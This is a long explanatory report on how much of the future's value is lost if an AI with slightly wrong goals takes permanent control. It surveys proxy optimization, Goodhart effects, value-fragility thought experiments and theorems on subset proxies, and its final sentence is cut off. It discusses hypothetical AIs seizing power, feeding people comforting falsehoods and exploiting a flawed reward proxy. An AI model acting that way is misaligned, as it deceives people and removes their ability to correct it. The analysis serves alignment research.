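# How much of the future's value is lost when an AI with nearly right goals becomes permanent

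## What is being compared and how value is measured

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. One of its older questions is how much goes wrong if a system's goal is almost, but not exactly, the one its makers had in mind. Suppose an AI more capable than any government takes permanent control of the future and protects people's health, freedom and happiness. But its makers left understanding out of its goal, so it gives no weight to whether anybody knows anything true. Nobody in this future is ill, coerced or sad. But wherever a comforting falsehood makes people slightly happier than the truth, or takes slightly fewer resources to supply, the AI supplies the falsehood. After some centuries, the world is full of contented people who are wrong about almost everything. What fraction of the future's potential value remains?

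Estimates of the loss range from almost none of the future's value to most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that human value is fragile, so a small error in the goal destroys most of what matters. The opposite view is that a world of healthy, free and happy people already has most of what anybody hopes for. This report takes the goal's permanence as given, however likely it is, to separate the size of the loss from its probability. It measures value by what humans would value after long, well-informed reflection, which may differ from what they value now.

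### Goals, proxies and optimization pressure

A value function gives each possible future a number for how good it is. Here $f$ is the human value function and $g$ is the AI's. A proxy is a goal that a system pursues in place of the true one, so $g$ is a proxy whenever it stands in for $f$ but differs from it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use the word for any $g$ that passes whatever test of similarity to $f$ the developers apply before deployment. The question about the contented and ignorant world is then what score $f$ gives to the future that scores highest on $g$.

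Designers use proxies because what they care about is often hard to measure, and a proxy can serve them well for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that even when a proxy and its target are positively correlated in ordinary cases, the policy that maximizes the proxy may not maximize the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization.

The loss of value depends heavily on optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score high on its goal. Cross and colleagues represent it by a number $k$. At $k = 0$, every outcome keeps its initial probability. As $k$ rises, the expected score on $g$ never falls, and as $k$ grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on outcomes whose score is close to the maximum. One simple rule with these properties multiplies each outcome's initial probability $p(x)$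 by $e^{kg(x)}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies the rule to a flawed proxy. A language model can give three answers to a question. The proxy gives 60% weight to an answer's true acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which the rarest answer happens to get full marks.

| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
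|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before any optimization, the average acceptability is 0.743, and the proxy correlates positively with the truth over these answers. At $k = 10$, the average rises to about 0.82 because the system mostly shifts from mediocre answers to good ones. At $k = 200$, it drops to about 0.55. In the limit, the model always gives the rare trick and the average falls to 0.4, even though the proxy has not changed.

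*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that some proxy improves on present performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough, however little information about the true goal the designers convey. It also proves that a sufficiently capable system that maximizes its proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers have conveyed an astronomical amount of information. In other models, strong optimization doesn't always end in catastrophe. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization keeps helping when extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme true values, but it becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. An AI that directs the whole future optimizes very strongly (high $k$), so a proxy's good record under weak optimization is poor evidence of how it would perform under such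 an AI.

### The scale

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. They define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things might go. Humanity could achieve such a future with exceptional luck and effort, but may not be able to achieve the best conceivable one.

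Suppose a future is better than extinction but worse than the best feasible future. Its value is the probability $p$ at which getting it for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability $p$ and extinction otherwise. The lottery is worse than the future when $p$ is close to 0 and better when $p$ is close to 1, and the two are equally good at some probability in between. For example, a future is worth 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

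"As good as" refers here to moral betterness, which might differ from what a nervous person would choose. Anyone who gives a peaceful and happy civilization a value of 0.6 has to accept that a 61% chance of something better, with a 39% chance that humanity ends, would be an improvement on it. Many people will reject that, and they should give the civilization a higher value. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that, with value defined this way, it is not intuitively obvious that wonderful-seeming futures fall far short of the best.

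They call a future worth at least 0.5 mostly-great, and one worth at least 0.9 near-best. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

The same method can assign values below zero. A terrible future is worth −1 if a coin flip between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as certain extinction. A bad future is worth −0.5 if the best feasible future needs only a one-in-three chance for the lottery to be as good as extinction. Theorems in this field often set zero at a different point. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues assign 0 to the worst imaginable state. They call a proxy "catastrophic" if it drives human value to the lowest available level, regardless of how that level compares with extinction.

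The scale only works for moral views that can rank any two lotteries consistently, and some views hold that certain futures can't be compared. Each score is also relative to one moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a small, free and happy society, their common-sense utopia, which scores 0.0001 on a view where value grows in proportion to resources and 0.8 on two views where value has an upper limit. Someone who finds the three views equally likely could average the scores and get about 0.53. But that average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

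### Lock-in and the price of permanence

A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers this definition, which comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in can also be defined as a state in which nobody can any longer change the goals that steer the future, but the essay objects that rulers who could change course and never will fix the future just as firmly. Riedel's narrower definition, which appears in the survey *what is lock in*, is closer to the case here. If the world has a single highest decision-maker, and it is an AI whose values do not change, then those values are locked in. A nearly right lock-in is the future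 that results when those values are nearly right.

The essay also describes how an AI might keep a goal constant. Its operators could store copies of the original system in many places and occasionally reload one to check that its working successors still follow the original goal. Human institutions have never had such a check, because founders die and their successors reinterpret what they wrote.

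A correctable error does damage only until people fix it. In a civilization that lasts a million years, a flaw that destroys a tenth of each year's value would destroy a tenth of the total if nobody could ever repair it. If someone repaired it after a century and the damage stopped there, the loss would be one hundred-thousandth of the total, which is ten thousand times smaller.

A permanent loss can also be compared directly with a risk of extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero but permanently lower civilization's value by 5%. Expected value would be 99% of civilization's full value without the government and 95% with it, so the safer world is worse in expectation. In general, permanently losing some share of a good future's value is exactly as bad as an equal chance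 of losing that future to extinction, so a flaw that sounds minor can matter a great deal.

Under the standard of reflective values, a goal can match everything its makers want when they fix it and still be only nearly right, because people may later recognize moral errors that its makers missed. Making the goal permanent would preserve those errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s with moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system built in 2026 might give too little weight to the welfare of digital minds, and people who recognize the omission by 2050 might find the system too entrenched to modify.

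### Four ways to be nearly right

"Nearly right" can mean at least four things, and the share of value that survives differs greatly between them.

The AI that gives no weight to understanding has a subset proxy, a goal that counts only some of the things the true value function counts. It would give up any amount of a missing item for the slightest gain in an item it does count. How much of the missing item disappears depends on whether the two compete. If understanding made people happier, the AI would supply plenty of it despite giving it no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an incomplete goal to cause an arbitrarily large loss of value.

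A tradeoff proxy counts everything that matters but gets the weights wrong. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. More of either always raises its score. Yet if it weighs meals heavily enough, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as the budget allows and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Unlike an AI whose goal omits satisfaction, it will never pass up a chance to improve satisfaction without serving fewer meals. It therefore always ends at an efficient combination of the two, and the possible damage depends on how bad the worst efficient combination is.

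A goal can also be right in almost all situations and badly wrong in a few. In another example from the same paper, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 when both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 when one of them makes a needless turn, and 0 when both turn and collide. The AI assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the collision 1.0. An inspector who checked settings at random would find the AI's values right three times out of four. Under strong optimization, the AI causes the collision every time, because it chooses the setting it scores highest, which is the one it scores wrongly.

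Finally, a goal may be off by a small amount everywhere, which is by far the least harmful case. If the AI's score for every possible future is within 0.01 of the true value, the future it chooses is at most 0.02 worse than the best one available, because it can overrate its choice by at most 0.01 and underrate the best by at most 0.01. Stronger optimization cannot push the loss past 0.02. But if the score is off by more than 0.01 for even one reachable future, this limit may not hold, and the loss can be much larger.

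Errors of each kind can be large or small. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system which placed slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea would already count as misaligned, since its goal is not quite what people want. Suppose that tea contributes at most 0.1 to the value of any future and that the AI overrates this contribution by 5%. It will then give up at most 0.005 of true value to get more tea, so the resulting future would be as good as the best one available for nearly every purpose.

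Thorstad contrasts the tea drinker's AI with two much graver conditions. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system assigns far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disvalue of disempowerment. Thorstad is asking whether AI systems would seize power, and he argues that evidence of some misalignment is not yet evidence of misalignment this severe. The same point applies to an AI that already has power, but scale complicates it. Suppose the AI values each cup of tea at a trillionth of the best feasible future, with no limit on the total. While tea is scarce, this goal is practically indistinguishable from a harmless one, but ten trillion cups would count for ten times as much as the best feasible future.

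## Thought experiments about leaving out one human value

Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile by imagining minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. His 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* opens with the claim that the future will contain almost nothing worth having unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals, for example when they decide that an old rule was unfair.

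The thesis allows for a very strange future. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures, markets and life stories no present-day human could understand, and he thinks success would look like that. But he argues that such a galaxy could not come about once human values stopped shaping the future. He expects something dull instead, such as an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips.

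### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky's first example removes boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Any mind searching for good options has to divide its effort between exploring new ones and exploiting the best it has found. If it cares only about the payoff, it stops exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the effort. People also want novelty for its own sake, so they would keep looking even after finding the best experience there is. A mind without that desire would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Yudkowsky has also imagined such an AI dismantling stars to build civilizations in which everyone lives through the same exciting moment, one he grants would be well worth having once.

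Another mind Yudkowsky imagines wants all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the reverse case, an AI cares about everything except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one consciously enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

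He concludes that in each case the future loses its value, even though the mind has kept nearly everything else. He thinks that losing any one of several human values would ruin the future, but that losing some others would not.

People can accept Yudkowsky's description of these futures and still disagree about how good they are. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, are content with the idea of repeating an ideal experience forever or living in an experience machine. If they still thought so after long reflection, the future without boredom could be close to the best possible by their values but nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's.

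The effect of leaving out boredom also depends on which values remain. A mind that still cared about making real discoveries couldn't satisfy that desire with a replay, because nobody discovers the same thing twice. Raising a child and learning an instrument also take time and involve change. Repetition would replace variety only if the remaining values reward single moments, or if the mind counts the thousandth replay of a discovery as a new discovery. Because human values overlap, an AI that lacked only boredom might still preserve a good deal of variety.

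### Two claims in one thesis

Yudkowsky's thesis combines two claims. The first is that good values don't arise by default, so a future that nobody steers toward them will lack them. The second, fragility, is that a goal system with almost all the right values may still produce a nearly worthless future.

Much of the essay defends the claim about defaults. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that wants paperclips would not recognize its goal as worthless and rewrite it, as some people hope, because it has no other values with which to object to paperclips. He also rejects the suggestion that any successful mind will share human boredom because boredom is useful. Efficient exploration is enough for that purpose, he replies, and the human taste for endless novelty is one particular mechanism that evolution happened to produce. In the discussion under the essay, he put the chance that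 an evolved alien species would share this taste at "medium" and the chance that it would have a sense of humor at "low".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later listed the two claims separately in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). The complexity thesis is that even idealized human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the shortest program that could specify them is long. A randomly generated goal is therefore very unlikely to call for a diverse civilization of beings who lead interesting lives. The fragility thesis concerns goals already close to right.

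One can accept the claim about defaults and reject the claim about fragility. Yudkowsky once compared his opponents to someone who expects a random lottery ticket to win, even though very few of the possible tickets do. The comparison supports the claim about defaults. But many lotteries also pay a prize for matching five numbers out of six. In such a lottery, a random ticket almost certainly wins nothing, but a ticket with one wrong number is still worth a lot. The designers of a nearly right AI have already got most of its goals right, so only the claim about fragility bears on how much value their mistake loses.

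Even MIRI accepted that some small differences might not be fatal. Its 2013 text discusses an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and understood their own thinking better, instead of following a list of good ideas from its programmers. MIRI hoped that if two teams each built such an AI correctly, the results would be about equally good even if one team's researchers were 20% kinder. It compared the problem to reaching a threshold, below which nearly everything is lost and above which further precision matters little.

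### Telephone numbers and phone books

MIRI illustrated the fragility of value with a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits correctly reaches a stranger or nobody, not a person who is 90% similar to Yudkowsky. Similarly, a goal system that is 90% right may not deliver 90% of the value.

A reader of this passage replied online with a different analogy. If a phone book loses one entry, the rest still works. He argued that people like fishing, snorkeling, clouds and many other things more or less independently, and that someone who loses one of these interests remains almost the same person.

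The analogies differ in how the parts combine. Suppose a future realizes each of ten values to a level between 0 and 1. The future's worth might be the product of the ten levels, $x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_{10}$, if the values work jointly, like digits, or their average if they work separately, like entries. In a mixed case, one value is a gate, and its level multiplies the average of the other nine. The table shows what happens when nine values are at their maximum and the tenth is lower.

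| How the values combine | Tenth value absent | Tenth value at half its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of all ten | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| One gate times the average of nine | 0 for the gate, 0.89 for any other | 0.5 for the gate, 0.94 for any other |

This mixed picture fits Yudkowsky's statement that some losses would ruin the future and others would not. Consciousness looks like a gate, since a pleasure nobody feels is not a pleasure and two unconscious machines can hardly be friends. The phone-book reply is right about fishing, which looks like an entry, but it can't show that there are no gates. People who change their hobbies are still conscious, so watching them doesn't show what would happen if a gate were lost.

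The loss may be large even if the values are separate. The average of 0.9 depends on the missing item scoring no lower than zero. If the item were the badness of torture, an AI that ignored it might allow enough torture to cancel out the value of everything else.

MIRI's version of the boredom case illustrates how a moderate error in the weight of one value can produce an extreme error in the outcome. It describes an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom, and that might spend most of its computing power replaying one experience with slightly different pixel colors. A species with a tenth of the human aversion to repetition may end up with far less than a tenth of the variety, because an optimizer that puts a low weight on variety may give it up altogether, as the restaurant AI did with customer satisfaction.

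### Learning a face without describing it

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that we can learn much from cases like these about the errors a real AI would have. In the usual example, someone tries to write down what makes a future good but forgets an item such as boredom or consciousness, so the written goal excludes it entirely. Grace argues that a system that learned its values from examples would seldom make this particular kind of small error.

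Grace compares values to faces. Someone defining a face in words might well forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many pictures of faces doesn't make that kind of mistake. Its idea of a face is imperfect, but most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. She expects a system that learned what human flourishing looks like across many situations to come much closer to human values than a written definition would, though not all the way. She also thinks critics underrate written definitions. The usual illustrations imagine a writer who spends an hour on the task, but a hundred people who spent a hundred years describing everything that could go wrong might get quite close.

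One reader objected that an AI which maximizes its learned model of human morality would look for the model's mistakes and exploit them. In the face example, a trained system scores every possible image for how much it resembles a face. If it draws at random from the images people usually take and keeps those with high scores, it will keep faces. If it searches all possible images for the highest score, it may find a pattern that no person would call a face, because the search favors images that the scoring system overrates. Grace's analogy is good evidence that learned concepts don't have large, obvious gaps, but weaker evidence about an AI that steers the whole future toward the maximum of a learned concept.

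Grace also questions whether an AI would gain power so suddenly that nobody could correct it. Corporations, political processes and most individuals already have goals that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them. If AI gradually joined this system, the outcome would depend on whether correction kept pace with its growing influence. Lock-in, by definition, ends the ability to correct it. But Grace adds that by the time an AI's values became permanent, they might be good enough to produce a future that people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one they could have devised with thousands of years of thought.

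This last suggestion could be true even if the loss is very large. How much of the best feasible future's value Grace's utopia preserves depends on which moral view is right, as it does for the common-sense utopia.

### What counts as a small error

A reviewer of Grace's post argued that she and the people who answered her were debating an incomplete question. He defined fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when the goals of those who steer the future change slightly. That depends on the kind of change and on how the goals produce the outcome. Two people can therefore agree about human values but disagree about fragility if one imagines an AI that maximizes a fixed goal and the other imagines many AI systems under human supervision.

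He gives the example of a quantilizer, a milder optimizer that chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the top one. In the earlier language model example, the proxy ranked a rare trick above a good answer. A full optimizer always gives the trick, for an acceptability of 0.4. A quantilizer that draws from the best-scoring tenth gives the trick a fifth of the time, since the trick makes up 2 of those 10 percentage points, and otherwise gives the good answer. Its average acceptability is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8, so the loss is much smaller even though the error in the goal is the same.

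When a permanent AI is in charge, much of the process is already settled. The remaining questions are how hard the AI optimizes and what kind of error its goal contains. The most highly rated comment under Grace's post pointed out that calling such an error "small" is ambiguous. Two goals that a person considers similar may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and nobody knows how to define the human sense of similarity precisely.

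The ambiguity affects another of Yudkowsky's claims, which Carlsmith quotes. Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. He says that as someone starts to mutate it, the value created by the resulting AI "falls off rapidly". But the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of how much a goal has changed. Changing one byte can reverse a goal if it turns a plus sign into a minus sign, or have no effect if it is in a programmer's comment. If "small" instead means that the AI's score for every possible future is nearly correct, the loss has to be small too, as the earlier example with errors of at most 0.01 showed.

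A participant in the discussion of the review sketched a simple model of sensitivity. Let $w^*$ be the best available world, and let $d_i$ be the distance between the AI's chosen world and $w^*$ in direction $i$. Near the best world, human value is approximately

$$f(w^* + d) \approx f(w^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is large for directions that people care about a lot and close to zero for those that hardly matter to them. If the AI's world is off by 0.1 in a direction with $\lambda = 2$, the loss is 0.01. In a direction with $\lambda = 100$, the same distance costs 0.5. The participant warned that the model has many problems. One is that it describes only worlds close to the best one, and a strong optimizer with a slightly wrong goal may end up far away. Still, it explains how one person can find value fragile and another find it robust when both have in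 mind errors of the same size.

### The same argument applied to two people

Carlsmith looks for a general argument that value is fragile to many kinds of small error, beyond Yudkowsky's three omissions. The best candidate he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. Like the language model's proxy, a slightly wrong goal may agree with the true one about ordinary options but not across the far larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. If the agreement breaks down completely there, an outcome's top score on the wrong goal gives no information about its true value, and the best estimate is the value of a random outcome. A random arrangement of matter is worthless, so the expected result is too.

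Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, since it doesn't establish when or how completely the agreement breaks down. But the argument isn't specific to AI, and it sets no minimum for how different the goals must be. If it holds for any difference, however small, it also holds for two people whose values differ slightly after reflection.

Human moral views seem to diverge when taken to extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups often think alike, read the same blogs and give similar advice about charity. With unlimited power, however, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and a negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians might also want different futures if their ideas of the ideal pleasure differed slightly.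 Selfish values diverge even more plainly, because each person wants good things for themselves.

Carlsmith calls the hope that people would come to agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defense. Another hope is that selfish desires can be satisfied, so people who have plenty for themselves may devote the rest of their resources to goals that others share. He replies that if this makes human rulers safer, designers might be able to give an AI desires that can be satisfied too.

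Someone who fully accepts the argument has to conclude that most people are like paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view. An AI that perfectly served one person's reflective values would then create a future that is nearly worthless by almost everyone else's values. Carlsmith extends this to changes within one person, whose values might shift slightly after they read a book or fall in love. Each person could then trust only their present self with the universe. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

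Accepting the argument also changes what a nearly right AI should be compared with. If a universe run by any one human would be nearly worthless to the others, much of the loss comes from giving a single agent complete control. Carlsmith argues that people have never shared exactly the same values, and have lived together partly because checks and balances meant they never had to find out what any one of them would do with unlimited power. He adds that dividing power isn't enough by itself, because a universe shared by many AI systems may be no better than one controlled by a single AI if none of them cares about anything good.

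Others will think the conclusion about humans refutes the argument. One participant in the phone-book discussion said he would be quite happy if his best friend, whose values differ slightly from his own, became superintelligent. Carlsmith also expects that very many humans would produce a far better outcome than paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to reject the claim that every small difference in values is ruinous under strong optimization.

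But this refutation doesn't show that a nearly right AI would preserve the future's value. People share bodies, genes and a common type of brain, and most of their differences may not reduce that value. An AI could be equally close to human values by some measure and still differ on something the rest of the value depends on. The intuition about the friend is also weak evidence, because nobody has seen what a friend would do with the power to rearrange galaxies. Still, for anyone who trusts the intuition, the human case rules out arguing directly from "not identical" to "worthless", so a defender of fragility has to say which differences matter.

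Carlsmith's examples all involve an agent that takes over everything and optimizes as hard as it can. In a later essay, he asks whether fragility depends on such extreme optimization. It doesn't for goals as far apart as human happiness and paperclips, since even an AI that optimizes weakly for paperclips produces very little that people value. For goals that are close, he thinks some degree of extreme optimization is necessary. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would mostly behave like one with the correct idea as long as it chose among familiar options. Their behavior would diverge only if they searched more widely or harder. He considers it an open question how much wider or harder the search must be, and for which differences.

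He also doubts that every very capable AI would optimize in this way. A paperclip maximizer has one simple goal and always wants more resources. Another AI might have many values, or get 99% of what it wants from a tiny part of the available resources, so it might have little reason to push any one value to an extreme. It could still be unsafe, because its values might not include what people care about.

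### The 2025 book and MacAskill's reply

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, puts little weight on the old fragility argument. Yudkowsky explains why in a passage quoted in Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He thinks present methods are too poor to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness, consciousness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He expects that training will get parts of the goal roughly right in the situations it covers, but that the outcomes that score highest in other situations will be very different from what the designers hoped for.

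Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed since 2009, when he described what would happen if an AI had all human values but one. By 2025 he considered such an AI too good to expect. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the two used to treat values as a utility function. It adds that they have tried to adopt a broader picture, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but still seem to think in the older terms.

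MacAskill, who published a short review of the book, holds that current AI systems are "imperfectly" but not "catastrophically" misaligned. Bensinger agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but he objects that more capable systems will keep finding options nobody anticipated. He thinks an AI whose goal looks nearly right among today's options may choose something terrible among the new ones. He predicts that an AI built in a race won't robustly want people to be happy, healthy and free.

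Bensinger expects a goal like that of the railway AI described earlier. Whether such a goal counts as nearly right depends on whether we judge it by how many situations it gets right or by its worst mistake. Evidence about today's systems mostly concerns familiar situations, so it can't settle a disagreement about options that don't exist yet.

MacAskill's answer to Bensinger shows that someone can be fairly optimistic that AI systems will do what people want and still expect most of the future's potential value to be lost. He puts the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, though he says the figure depends on the exact definition, and he thinks the book greatly overstates the danger. But he expects humanity to get the future badly wrong even if alignment goes well.

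### How often a small error is ruinous

A single convincing case is enough to show that some omissions are ruinous. If a universe of unconscious discoverers is worthless, then an AI with nine-tenths of human values does not always secure nine-tenths of the value. But these examples can't show what fraction of omissions would be ruinous, because Yudkowsky chose consciousness as a value whose absence would be disastrous, and his critic chose fishing as one whose absence would not.

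That fraction matters even if it is small, because a goal that an AI learns from examples could contain many errors. Suppose each error independently has a 1% chance of being ruinous. The probability that a goal with 100 errors has no ruinous ones is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the chance per error is 0.01%, that probability rises to about 99%. The thought experiments are consistent with either error rate, so choosing between them would require a sample of the errors that AI systems actually acquire, collected without regard to how harmful they are.

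## Theorems about goals that leave something out

Unlike a thought experiment, which tests one omission at a time, a mathematical model can cover every omission of a certain kind, but only in worlds that fit its assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, built such a model to study when an AI that pursues only some of the things people value will eventually make people worse off.

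In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers $s_1, \dots, s_L$, called attributes, one for each thing that people care about. One attribute might measure health and another understanding. Human value $f(s)$ rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

Resources are limited, so the AI can only bring about states with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C(s)$ is the resources a state requires minus the resources available. Raising any attribute takes resources, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$, the worst level it can reach.

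The AI's goal $g$ is a subset proxy, meaning it depends on fewer than $L$ attributes. $g$ increases with each attribute it includes. Starting from the present state, the AI moves the world through a sequence of feasible states until $g$ is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about which sequence it follows or which algorithm it uses.

### Why the uncounted attributes hit bottom

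Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the AI's goal counts happiness but ignores understanding, and the AI settles on a state in which people still understand a little. Lowering their understanding slightly would free some resources without changing the AI's score, and spending those resources on happiness would raise it. The original state therefore didn't have the highest possible score, so the AI would not have settled there. The same argument works at any level of understanding above the lower bound.

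The AI in this proof removes the last bit of understanding only because that bit uses resources that could make someone happier. It isn't hostile to understanding, and it may weigh all the attributes it does count exactly as people do.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof assumes only that the AI's utility always increases with what it counts, and places no restriction on human value. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people don't value for itself but that usually accompanies something they do value. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. More papers may mean more good research at first. But original and significant work takes time that could go into further papers, so the department eventually trades quality for quantity, flooding the journals with variations on the same paper,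 and the correlation between the two breaks down.

The theorem shows what happens to the missing attributes, but not how much their loss matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not be worse than the alternatives.

### How much survives when two of four things are missing

Their main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and limits on users' attention and screen space require that the squares of the attributes sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the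 designers choose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give numerical lower bounds for this example, so calculating what survives requires assuming some. Zero is the natural choice, because the constraint behaves as the model requires only above zero. Below zero, lowering an attribute increases its square, which uses up resources instead of freeing them.

With lower bounds of zero, the best state has all four attributes at 5, since 4 × 5² = 100, for a total of 20. A system that counts only two attributes raises each to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the best. It keeps more than half because it puts the freed resources into the two attributes it counts, which people also value. In general, under this constraint, a goal that counts $J$ of $L$ equally important attributes keeps $\sqrt{J/L}$ of the best total, so a goal that omits one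 attribute in ten keeps about 95%.

Now suppose the value of the outcome is the product of the attributes instead of their sum, so any attribute at zero makes the outcome worthless. The best state still has every attribute at 5, and its value is now 625. The system's final state is the same as before, but it is worth 7.07 × 7.07 × 0 × 0 = 0. The same AI with the same omission therefore keeps 71% of the future's value if the attributes are added and none of it if they are multiplied.

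A product need not give such an extreme result if something keeps the missing attributes from falling to zero. The table repeats the calculation with higher minimum values for all four attributes.

| Lower bound | Level of each counted attribute | Share kept if value is a sum | Share kept if value is a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 71% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.00 | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | 6.78 | 88% | 29% |
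| 3 | 6.40 | 94% | 59% |

When value is a product of several attributes, even a modest guaranteed minimum for each attribute the AI's goals leave out preserves much of the value. A minimum of 3, which is 60% of the ideal level, preserves 59%. Arguments that very good futures are rare also treat value as a product, but they don't depend on an AI pushing any factor to its minimum.

These percentages are based on the assumption that a world with all four attributes at zero is as good as extinction, but the model doesn't include a value for extinction. If extinction had a value of 10 in the additive case, the system's final state would score (14.1 − 10) / (20 − 10), or about 0.41. If extinction had a value of 15, the final state would be worse than extinction.

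### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which an omission can cause an arbitrarily large loss. For every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worth less than $u$.

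If the condition holds, then for any subset proxy, any attribute it omits and any level $u$, however low, the AI's optimization ends with a value no higher than $u$ if that attribute's lower bound is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too.

The proof extends the earlier argument. If the set of states worth at least $u$ is compact, one of them has the highest score on the AI's goal. If an omitted attribute in that state is above its lower bound, lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on a counted attribute produces a state that scores higher on the AI's goal than any state worth at least $u$. An AI that reaches its maximum therefore ends up in a state worth less than $u$.

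Neth gives a case in which compactness fails and the omission does no harm. Two attributes satisfy $x + y \le 5$, human value is $x + 2y$, and the AI counts only $y$. Giving up a unit of $x$ allows one more unit of $y$, which people value twice as much, so maximizing $y$ alone also maximizes human value.

Such cases are rare if the counted attributes have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that, given some technical conditions, compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. The AI then gives up more and more of the missing attribute for improvements that matter less and less to people.

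Another of Neth's examples makes the theorem easier to see. People value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so human value is $x + y$. The constraint is

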